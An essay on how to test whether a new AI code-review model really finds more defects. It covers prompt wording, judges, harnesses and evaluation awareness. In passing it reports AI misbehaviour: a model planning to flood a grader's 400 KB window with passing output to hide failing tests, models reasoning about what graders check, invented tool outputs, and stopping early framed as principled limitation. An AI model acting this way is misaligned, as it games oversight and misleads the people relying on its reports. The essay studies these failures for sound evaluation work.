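A tester would conclude that the new model was worse from the first prompt alone and better from the second alone. Averaging the two prompts gives 66% for the old model and 63% for the new one, which hides almost all of the change. The interaction between model and prompt shows that the new model follows the instruction more closely. It flags at least as many defects as the old one when the prompt asks for everything, so its low recall under the conservative prompt is not a loss of ability. Anthropic's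 guide to Opus 4.8 predicts this pattern for review prompts written for earlier models.

Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a simple difference, because it combines the errors of four results. With 100 separate defects for each combination of model and prompt, the standard error is 9.3 points and the 95% interval runs from 4 to 40. With 400 defects each, the interval runs from 13 to 31. The claim that the new model has lost no ability also depends on its 8-point lead under the broader prompt. With 100 defects, the interval for that lead is −4 to +20, so a small loss is still possible.

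Limits at the ends of the scale can also produce interactions, since a model with 90% recall cannot gain 30 points, but they don't explain this one. The order of the models reverses here, and no change of scale can remove a reversal.

If the new model had scored 48% and 56%, both models would have gained eight points from the broader prompt and the interaction would be zero. The new model's score would then be 14 points lower than the old model's under either prompt. It might have become worse at finding defects, or it might find them but not report them all under either prompt.

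Yang and Wang found that a real model's judgements depended heavily on what it was asked to report, though they tested engineering problems rather than code. When Opus 5 had to give a full set of answers with one overall status, it accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs. When asked only whether each design was feasible, it rejected all 40 and didn't wrongly reject any of the 40 possible ones. The 21 errors therefore can't be explained by an inability to judge feasibility. In 10 of them, Opus 5 even wrote that the load or speed exceeded the limit, yet gave the status as "solved". A model reviewing code could similarly describe a bug and still approve the change, and a test harness that checks only the verdict would count the bug as missed.

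### Rewording the prompt

A model can reasonably respond differently to the two prompts in the crossed design, because their instructions differ. But if the conclusion changes when the tester only paraphrases a prompt, for example by replacing "report every defect" with "list all the bugs you find", the conclusion is a test artefact.

Several studies have found that trivial changes to a prompt can have large effects. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between examples shifted accuracy by up to 30 points. That paper also cites earlier work in which changes in formatting shifted performance by up to 76 points.

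Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 2 model ranged from 25% to 90% when a program scored the answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave to each option. The standard deviation across prompts was 28 points. When a model judge read the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

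The scoring method also affected how much the models' rankings depended on the prompt. Among four open models, the average correlation between the rankings from different prompts was 0.30 with the scoring program and 0.92 with the judge. But on a mathematics benchmark where the program could recognise equivalent formulas, its rankings were as stable as the judge's.

These results are good evidence against rigid scoring, but weaker evidence that wording no longer matters. Human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark and found that, for 73% of the questions, the answers to the 12 prompts were either all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, at least one wording changed the outcome, even though the averages were stable. The questions also had short reference answers, whereas a code reviewer must decide how many problems to report and how serious each one is.

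A tester should therefore repeat the crossed experiment with perhaps five wordings of each prompt. If the interaction is between 15 and 28 points for all five, the claim about the new model is fairly safe. If it is 22 points for one wording and close to zero for the rest, the result applies only to that wording.

A change in wording may also work only on the items where the tester first saw its effect. On their original 20 impossible beams, Yang and Wang raised Opus 5's rejections from 3 to 10 by rewording the rule for declining, and to 14 by asking for a separate status for each answer. On new items, Opus 5 again rejected four more beams with separate statuses than with the reworded rule, though the difference was not significant, and it rejected fewer disks.

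### Swapping the harness and the judge

Before attributing a difference to the model, the tester should run both models in at least one other harness. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared a small model with a larger one from the same family in three agents. The larger model scored higher overall, but its advantage was more than twice as large in an agent called pi as in the other two. A test in pi alone would have shown the correct direction of the change but overestimated its usual size.

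If a loss appears in a company's product but not through its API, the product's software is the likely cause, as it was with Claude Code in April 2026. If it appears in every harness, the model is a more likely cause, unless the harnesses share a prompt or a filter.

Changing the judge takes less work, because the tester can store the review comments and have a second model score them. The tester should hide from both judges which model wrote each comment. When Hua and colleagues replaced a Gemini judge with a GPT judge on the science questions, no model's average accuracy changed by more than one point. This is weak evidence about code review, where it is much harder to say whether a comment matches a defect. In *CR-Bench-v2*, the choice of judge determined which of two GPT-5 models had the higher recall. If two judges rank the models differently, a person should read the comments they scored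 differently.

### Testing with sound code

The crossed design measures only recall, so the tester should also give both models corrected versions of the same code under the same prompts. Suppose the old model flags 30% of the corrected samples when asked to report everything. If the new model also flags 30%, its higher recall means it has become better at telling defective code from sound code. If it flags 50%, its d′ is 0.77 against the old model's 1.05, so the higher recall comes from a lower threshold for flagging code.

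Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, show why these controls are necessary. They gave eight models vulnerable and safe code in three programming languages and changed only the surrounding text. They varied the stated author (for example, a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer), the description of the task, or an earlier verdict of "safe" or "vulnerable". The task description had the largest effect, with an average shift of 33.2% between the reassuring and alarming versions. The earlier verdict shifted results by 23.5% and the stated author by 18.4%.

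The alarming versions raised recall, but false alarms rose by nearly as much and precision hardly changed. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the vulnerability. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the context changed the models' willingness to flag code without improving their ability to detect vulnerabilities. They limited explanations to ten words, which may have made it harder for a model to show that it had found the right flaw. They also compared a reassuring text with an alarming one, so an ordinary change of wording should have a smaller effect.

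CodeRabbit's test of Opus 4.7 has no such control. The system posted 640 comments with Opus 4.7 and 558 with the usual models, so some of the 13 additional catches may come from posting more comments. Flores reports that an evaluator marked all 640 comments as actionable, but an actionable comment can still be wrong. As in CodeRabbit's test of Opus 4.8, the baseline was a mix of models, so even a real gain wouldn't show that Opus 4.7 is better than Opus 4.6.

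Testers can check some of the defects a model reports by running the code. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the model's corrected version against tests, including extra ones based on the task description. If the original passes every test, the reported defect probably doesn't exist. This works best for small programs with a precise description, and it cannot confirm or rule out a defect in behaviour that no test covers.

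### Testing with fresh defects

To check whether a new model's lead comes from memorisation, the tester repeats the test on fresh defects that neither model can have seen in training. The gap between the models matters more than their scores, since the fresh defects may be harder. If the new model leads by 12 points on the public test and by 11 on the fresh defects, memorisation is an unlikely explanation. If the lead falls to 2 points, and the fresh set is large enough to measure the drop, much of the original lead was specific to the public test.

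Results can shrink on fresh data even without memorisation. In the experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the agents improved their programs using flights from 2005 and 2006. On flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code. The larger model still had an advantage, but pi's especially large gain was no longer distinguishable from the other agents' gains. A team that repeatedly adjusts its review prompt to the same 100 defects could see a similar loss on 100 new ones.

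### Tests built from an older model's failures

Test builders often collect difficult cases by taking those that a current model gets wrong. This makes the next model look better than it is. Suppose an old model reviews 1,000 defects. It always catches 400, always misses 200, and catches each of the other 400 half the time. In one run it misses about 400, and the tester uses these as the new test.

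| | Recall on all 1,000 defects | Recall on the 400 selected defects |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, run used for selection | 60% | 0% |
| Old model, second run | 60% | 25% |
| New model with unrelated misses | 60% | 60% |

When retested on the defects it originally missed, the old model appears to improve from 0% to 25% because some of those misses were bad luck. The new model appears 35 points better than the old one on these defects, although both catch 60% of all defects. This apparent advantage would be smaller if the new model tended to miss the same defects as the old one.

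Anthropic describes a test of this kind in the system card for Opus 4.8. Its 500 prompts ask the model to do tasks such as running code or reading a file, without giving it the necessary tool. The model fails if it pretends to have used the tool and invents the output. Anthropic built the set from cases in which Opus 4.6 had failed, and warns that Opus 4.6 will therefore appear to score lower than other models.

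Opus 4.8 had the best score on this set. Its lead over Opus 4.6 is weak evidence of how much the models improved. Its lead over Opus 4.7 is better evidence, because Anthropic didn't select the prompts based on that model's errors, but Opus 4.7 may still share some weaknesses with Opus 4.6. The card has another set of 500 prompts, which refer to missing attachments or earlier conversations that never took place, and doesn't mention selecting these prompts in that way. On that set, Opus 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview and slightly below Opus 4.7, although the confidence intervals overlap. The two sets test different situations, so selection may not be why the models rank differently.

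In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the easy examples from four language tests, using each of 18 models in turn to decide which examples were easy. The filtered tests were harder for nearly all models, especially those built on the same base as the filtering model. The ranking of the models also changed depending on which model was used as the filter.

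Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators had disagreed. A code review test would probably have the same problem, because some of the "defects" that a model misses are sound code mislabelled as defective. A test built from the misses contains a higher share of these labelling errors, and a model then scores higher by flagging sound code.

One remedy is to select difficult defects using several models from different developers, including the new one, and then score every model on fresh runs. This treats the models more evenly but doesn't remove the bias towards disputed cases. Keeping a random sample of all the defects alongside the difficult ones is safer. If the new model leads only on the difficult set, the selection may have produced the lead.

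### Matching results to a diagnosis

The table below describes clear cases, and a real upgrade may combine several of them. For example, a new model can find more defects but also set a higher threshold for reporting them, so its recall may not change. "Irrelevant changes" are those that shouldn't affect the claim, such as a paraphrase, another competent judge or new defects of the same kind. Asking the model to report everything instead of only serious problems is a relevant change, so the table treats it separately.

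| Diagnosis | Repeated runs | Irrelevant changes to the test | Both models told to report everything | Flags on sound code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The gap shrinks towards zero or changes sign | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern |
| Setup artefact | The gap persists | The gap disappears or reverses | Depends on the wording, judge or harness | May change with the setup |
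| Moved threshold | The gap persists | The gap persists | The gap usually narrows or reverses | Fall when recall falls, rise when recall rises |
| Changed ability | The gap persists | The gap persists | The gap persists | Stay level or move in the opposite direction to recall |

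## Whether a result from a test holds in real use

A new model can flag more defects than its predecessor in every version of a test without flagging more in real use. All the versions may share a problem that rewording the prompt or replacing the judge can't reveal. For example, the tasks may all be too short, or the model may recognise them all as tests.

### Short tasks and long sessions

In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic describes its diligence tests, including the flawed-analysis and code-summary tests, as relatively simple "toy" evaluations. The tests are also short, and Anthropic warns that they are less predictive of behaviour in long sessions, where Claude is most likely to leave problems unreported.

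In a long session, the model has more failures to report, and some may be hundreds of steps back when it writes its summary. The number of failures alone can change how an improvement looks to users. Suppose the old model omits 15% of the failures it should report and the new one 3.7%, with each omission independent of the others. In sessions with one failure, the old model's summary is incomplete about four times as often as the new model's. In sessions with 20 failures, the old model's summary is incomplete 96% of the time and the new model's 53%. The new model still omits only about a quarter as many failures, but users can't safely assume that either model's summary is complete.

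Anthropic's monitoring of its internal traffic, which covers both real work and test runs, caught one failure that a short test could hardly produce. Opus 4.8 was working in a harness in which a second model read the last 400 KB of the transcript and told Opus 4.8 to keep going if that text showed signs of failing tests. Opus 4.8 decided that some of the failing tests were poor measures of its solution's quality. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to generate enough output from passing tests to push the earlier failures out of the 400 KB. The plan could not have worked in a session with a transcript shorter than 400 KB. Attempts to get around such graders are very rare, according to the card, so this case shows only what long sessions make possible.

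People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it was overconfident about facts, although it had improved more than tenfold on the overconfidence test. Both can be true, because the test covers only unfamiliar commands. The feedback also doesn't include a count of how often people made the same complaints about earlier models. Anthropic concedes that some of the feedback doesn't match its measurements, but sees no important contradiction. The tests in the card are also mostly of the model itself, so they would miss a change in a product such as Claude Code.

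Coding benchmarks have a similar gap between passing the test and satisfying a user. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests and would have rejected many of them. The models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so the result doesn't show that the models could not have produced acceptable patches. METR also doesn't object to using benchmarks to compare models, and a benchmark that exaggerates what every model achieves can still rank them correctly.

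### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. It matters for disclosure tests because a model may write an admission because it expects a grader to look for one, a reason it would not have in ordinary use.

Anthropic says the most concerning trend in Opus 4.8's training was the model's growing tendency to speculate about graders. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model wrote about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Sometimes it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, and sometimes it speculated that the task "might be a trap". In one case, an early version had to add a post to a shop's social media schedule. Nobody had mentioned a grader, but the model listed what "the grader probably checks" and went through the list item by item. The worry is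 that a model that reasons this way puts looking successful ahead of doing the task well.

Anthropic found no clear cases of such open reasoning in the final model, and misleading claims about success became rarer overall. However, a model may consider a grader without writing about it. When Anthropic translated the model's internal activity during training into text, about 5% of the sampled episodes showed signs that the model was aware of a grader. In about 0.5%, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to the grader, though that figure includes some harmless cases and depends on how the researchers worded their prompt. If the translations are right, someone who reads only the visible reasoning will miss most of this awareness.

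Anthropic also tried to measure the effect directly, by suppressing the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness. Important omissions and deception of users both rose modestly, which suggests that evaluation awareness makes Opus 4.8 slightly more candid. But in one case, suppressing a meaningless pattern as a control reduced the model's remarks about being tested by roughly as much, so some of the change may come from disturbing the model rather than from removing its evaluation awareness.

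A modest effect on one model can still distort a comparison between two. Suppose two models both disclose 98% of flaws when they suspect a test and 80% when they don't. The old model suspects a test in half of the test sessions and the new one in 90%:

Old model: 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 80% = 89%

New model: 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% ≈ 96%

In the test, the new model discloses defects at a rate 7 percentage points higher than the old model, but in real use, if neither model suspects a test, both disclose 80% of defects. Repeating the test would give the same misleading result every time.

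The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude models real deployment data and synthetic reproductions of the same tasks, and measured how well the models could tell them apart when asked. In the Opus 4.8 card, accuracy was 79% for Opus 4.8 and 68% for Opus 4.7. In Anthropic's card for Opus 5, with new prompts, it was 95% for Opus 5 and 86% for Opus 4.8.

On the same prompts, the gain is 95 − 86 = 9 points. Taking each model's score from its own card would give a gain of 95 − 79 = 16 points. The 7-point difference comes from the rise in Opus 4.8's score from 79 to 86. The new prompts may explain that rise, but so may a change in the model, because the institute had tested an early checkpoint (a version saved during training) for the first card. Nine points is still a substantial gain this close to the top of the scale, since errors fell from 14% to 5%.

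A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily think about tests unprompted. In the institute's main test of whether a model would sabotage safety research, Opus 4.8 said without prompting that it might be in a test in 26.3% of cases, and Opus 4.7 did so in 21.7%. When the models took over a session in which the sabotage had already begun, the rates were 1.2% for Opus 4.8 and 3.4% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 was better at telling tests from real use, but whether it mentioned its suspicions more often than Opus 4.7 depended on the set-up. In the Anthropic card for Opus 5, the institute warns that models may act on a suspicion without expressing it, so the institute can't be confident that good behaviour in its tests represents behaviour in deployment.

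### Judges from the same family

Evaluation awareness and the choice of judge both raise problems of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the trait it is meant to measure. In the assessment of Opus 4.8, its predecessor Opus 4.7 summarised the training transcripts and rated them for concerning behaviour. Opus 4.7 also scored how well the new model followed Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The two investigators in the automated audit were Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals.

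Models from the same family may overlook the same things, so their agreement may show only that they are consistent, not that they are correct. Suppose an old and a new model each leave out something important in 20 of 100 sessions. The judge detects 15 of the old model's omissions but only 10 of the new model's, because it overlooks more of the same things as the new model. The omission rate then appears to fall from 15% to 10%, although the true rate is 20% for both. Anthropic's experiment with labelled transcripts can't detect this error, because the judge in the example isn't favouring either model.

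There are good practical reasons for using Claude models anyway. The audit involved 2,600 sessions per model. At ten minutes a session, a person would need over 430 hours to read one model's sessions, while Anthropic reports spending a little over a hundred hours of expert time on the whole assessment. People also inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts. The two investigators generally agreed, and switching between them never reversed a significant difference between two models. Some of the most relevant tests hardly depend on a judge's opinion because they check facts, such as whether an average in a data analysis is correct.

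A Claude model can also criticise Anthropic's work. Mythos Preview reviewed a near-final draft of the assessment, with access to internal discussions, and called it broadly accurate. It also pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 games its training, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements of this would be desirable. The review also recommended more discussion of a pattern in which Opus 4.8 stopped early and presented this as a principled limitation. This is some evidence against simple favouritism, but a reviewer from the same model family could still miss problems that the other models in the family miss.

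The best answer to the objection is an outside run of Petri, a public audit tool that Anthropic released and the nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains. Meridian and the UK AI Security Institute ran it on models from several developers. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 acted as the investigator, and Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored every session. The published score is the average of the three, so a Claude judge that was too lenient by 0.6 points would shift it by only 0.2. Opus 4.8 did better than the other publicly available models on nearly every measure.

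That makes it unlikely that the good overall results are mainly due to using Claude models as judges. It is weaker evidence of whether Opus 4.8 discloses defects, because the run scored six traits, including deception and sycophancy, but not important omissions or silence about the model's own bad work. The run also used only 346 scenarios, about a quarter as many as the internal audit. It simulated all the users and tools, so the model could still have recognised that it was being tested.

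### Continuing real sessions

To make a test more realistic, a tester can take the record of a real session, cut it off at an interesting point, such as just after the code has failed a test, and let each model continue from there. This is often called resampling, and it puts each model in the same situation, with all the clutter of a real project.

Anthropic checked whether the sessions in its audit looked real to Opus 4.8. It added a final turn to each transcript, asking the model how likely the session was to be synthetic, and compared the ratings with those for 89 real sessions from inside the company. The model easily picked out fully simulated sessions, even though Anthropic had worked hard to make them realistic. The model had more trouble with sessions that continued real coding work on a sandboxed computer.

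Those sessions consisted almost entirely of real text, with a few synthetic turns at the end. The low rate of recognition may therefore reflect the real text and be weak evidence about the synthetic turns, in which the tester observes the model. A model could also hide its suspicions by giving false ratings, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Resampling can also mislead because the model inherits decisions it might never have made. A new model that always reads the documentation first would rarely end up with the broken configuration from which the session continues, so a poor result there may not matter much to its users. The choice of sessions can also skew the results. Anthropic resampled sessions in which Claude had already acted recklessly, and notes that these are the most likely source of any bias in its comparisons. A test built from an older model's failures may make the newer model look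 better than it is. A company's own sessions may also differ greatly from those of its customers.

### Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout, a company gives the new model to some users before others. If it chooses them at random and compares them with users who still have the old model over the same period, it is running an A/B test. The groups then differ only by chance and in the model they use. The tasks are real, although the model may still mistake them for a test.

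Google Research's *Resolving code review comments with ML* describes an older rollout of a model that suggests code edits in response to reviewers' comments. In tests on past data, the model could handle 52% of comments at a target precision of 50%, and this result held in a beta and then in a full internal launch.

Test results don't always carry over to real use. Anthropic measured the emotional tone of Opus 5's replies in audits and in A/B tests with users. In the audits, Opus 5 had the highest apparent wellbeing of any model tested. In the A/B tests, negative emotion was mild and rare, but it occurred 1.3 to 1.5 times as often as with earlier models. Someone who read only the audit results would probably have expected it to be less common. The two measures aren't identical, though, and emotional tone is unrelated to flagging defects.

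Without random assignment, a change in use is very hard to attribute to a new model. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company over 28 months, during which Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They looked for a jump in the number of pull requests per developer after each release. As a check, they also tested a date in August 2025, when no new model had come out, and found an equally large effect. Developers were using AI more every month, so any date in that period looked like the start of an increase.

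Even a randomised rollout needs an outcome to measure, and serious outcomes are rare. Suppose developers revert 2% of the pull requests that the old model reviewed and 1.5% of those that the new one reviewed. The company in the study would need about 10,800 pull requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. It handled about 7,000 a month on average, so the experiment would take about three months, and a newer model might be available by then.

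### Comments that developers act on

A quicker measure is the share of review comments that lead to a change in the code. Martian's *Code Review Bench* uses it as precision in its online part, which samples pull requests on which AI reviewers have left comments. A language model first extracts the suggestions from the reviewer's comments. It then reads the later commits to see what the developer fixed, and decides which suggestions match the fixes. The same matches give the recall:

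Recall = fixes that match a suggestion ÷ all fixes after the review

Recall here is the share of fixes that the reviewer prompted or anticipated. A defect that nobody notices never gets fixed, so it doesn't count as a miss.

Suppose a pull request contains ten defects. An AI reviewer posts eight comments, four about real defects and four about style. The developer acts on three comments of each kind, and also fixes one defect that only a colleague found. Martian's method gives a precision of 6 ÷ 8 = 75% and a recall of 6 ÷ 7 = 86%. But only half of the comments were about defects, and the AI reviewer found only four of the ten. Filtering the dashboard by severity would remove some of the trivial issues, but the results would still omit the five defects that neither the AI reviewer nor the colleague noticed.

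The sampling hides some failures completely. If an AI reviewer posts nothing on a defective pull request, that pull request isn't sampled as one the reviewer commented on. A model that became more reluctant to comment could therefore miss many more defects with little drop in measured recall.

In *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得*, a post for the vendor CodeRabbit, Nakatsugawa (2026) reports how the company's tool did on about 300,000 pull requests in January and February 2026. Its precision was 49.2% and its recall was 53.5%, the highest recall of ten tools. These figures support the claim that CodeRabbit's comments covered a larger share of the changes that developers went on to make in the projects that use it. They do not establish the post's stronger claim that CodeRabbit finds more real bugs than any other tool.

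CodeRabbit had a lower F1 score in the offline part, where all tools review the same pull requests. Nakatsugawa blames the list of known issues, which was compiled by two other vendors and left out some real problems that CodeRabbit flagged. This is plausible, since an incomplete list penalises a tool that comments a lot. Developers also acted on CodeRabbit's comments about as often as on those of tools that comment half as much, which suggests that the extra comments aren't mostly noise. But online scores can be too generous for the reasons above, so the disagreement between the online and offline scores doesn't show which is more accurate. To find out, someone would have to read the comments that count as useful online but would count as wrong offline.

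A vendor can also raise the share of accepted comments without finding more defects. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* explains that the company's AI reviewer targets the issues developers most often act on, namely readability, bugs and maintainability. Most comments on readability and maintainability don't concern defects. The tool also lets developers apply each suggestion with one click, which makes them more likely to accept suggestions they would not have bothered to type.

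### When fewer people check the code

The study by He and colleagues also shows that pull requests can increase faster than the number of reviewers when a company sets out to produce more code. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the number of pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 to 44 a month, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

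| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If the shares and the total volume are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew to about nine times what it was. People still approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. Some of these reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but the median reviewer's approvals without a comment roughly doubled, while the number of reviews in which they commented stayed at about three a month.

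Merge rates stayed almost the same, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. The results are weaker evidence that the AI reviewers caught the defects human reviewers would have caught.

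The share of reverts fell partly because pull requests grew faster than reverts. Reverts per developer rose by 40% while all pull requests rose by 80%, so the share fell by about a fifth. A revert also requires someone to notice the problem. The company may have marked mainly safer changes as AI-written, and defects that cause trouble only after months would not yet have appeared.

The decline in human review probably extends beyond this company, which is unusual in having an unlimited budget for AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. Pull requests with traces of AI authorship were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to receive a human review. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific accounts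 may have caused it. Among accounts that the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull requests, including those with no sign of AI.

AI reviewers' scores are harder to interpret when people review less. Suppose that, in a typical set of pull requests, an AI reviewer prompts six fixes and human reviewers prompt six others. The AI's recall is 50% by Martian's formula. If people then comment half as often and prompt only three fixes, the AI's recall rises to 67%, although it finds the same things as before. A company that upgraded its model during the same months could easily attribute the rise to the upgrade.

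To find missed defects, the company has to check code that received no comments. It can run the old and new models on the same incoming pull requests, show developers only one model's comments, and have experienced engineers review a random sample of the changes on which a model made no comments. If they find a defect in 10 of 200 sampled changes, the rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 9%. The engineers will miss some defects too, so this rate is a minimum.
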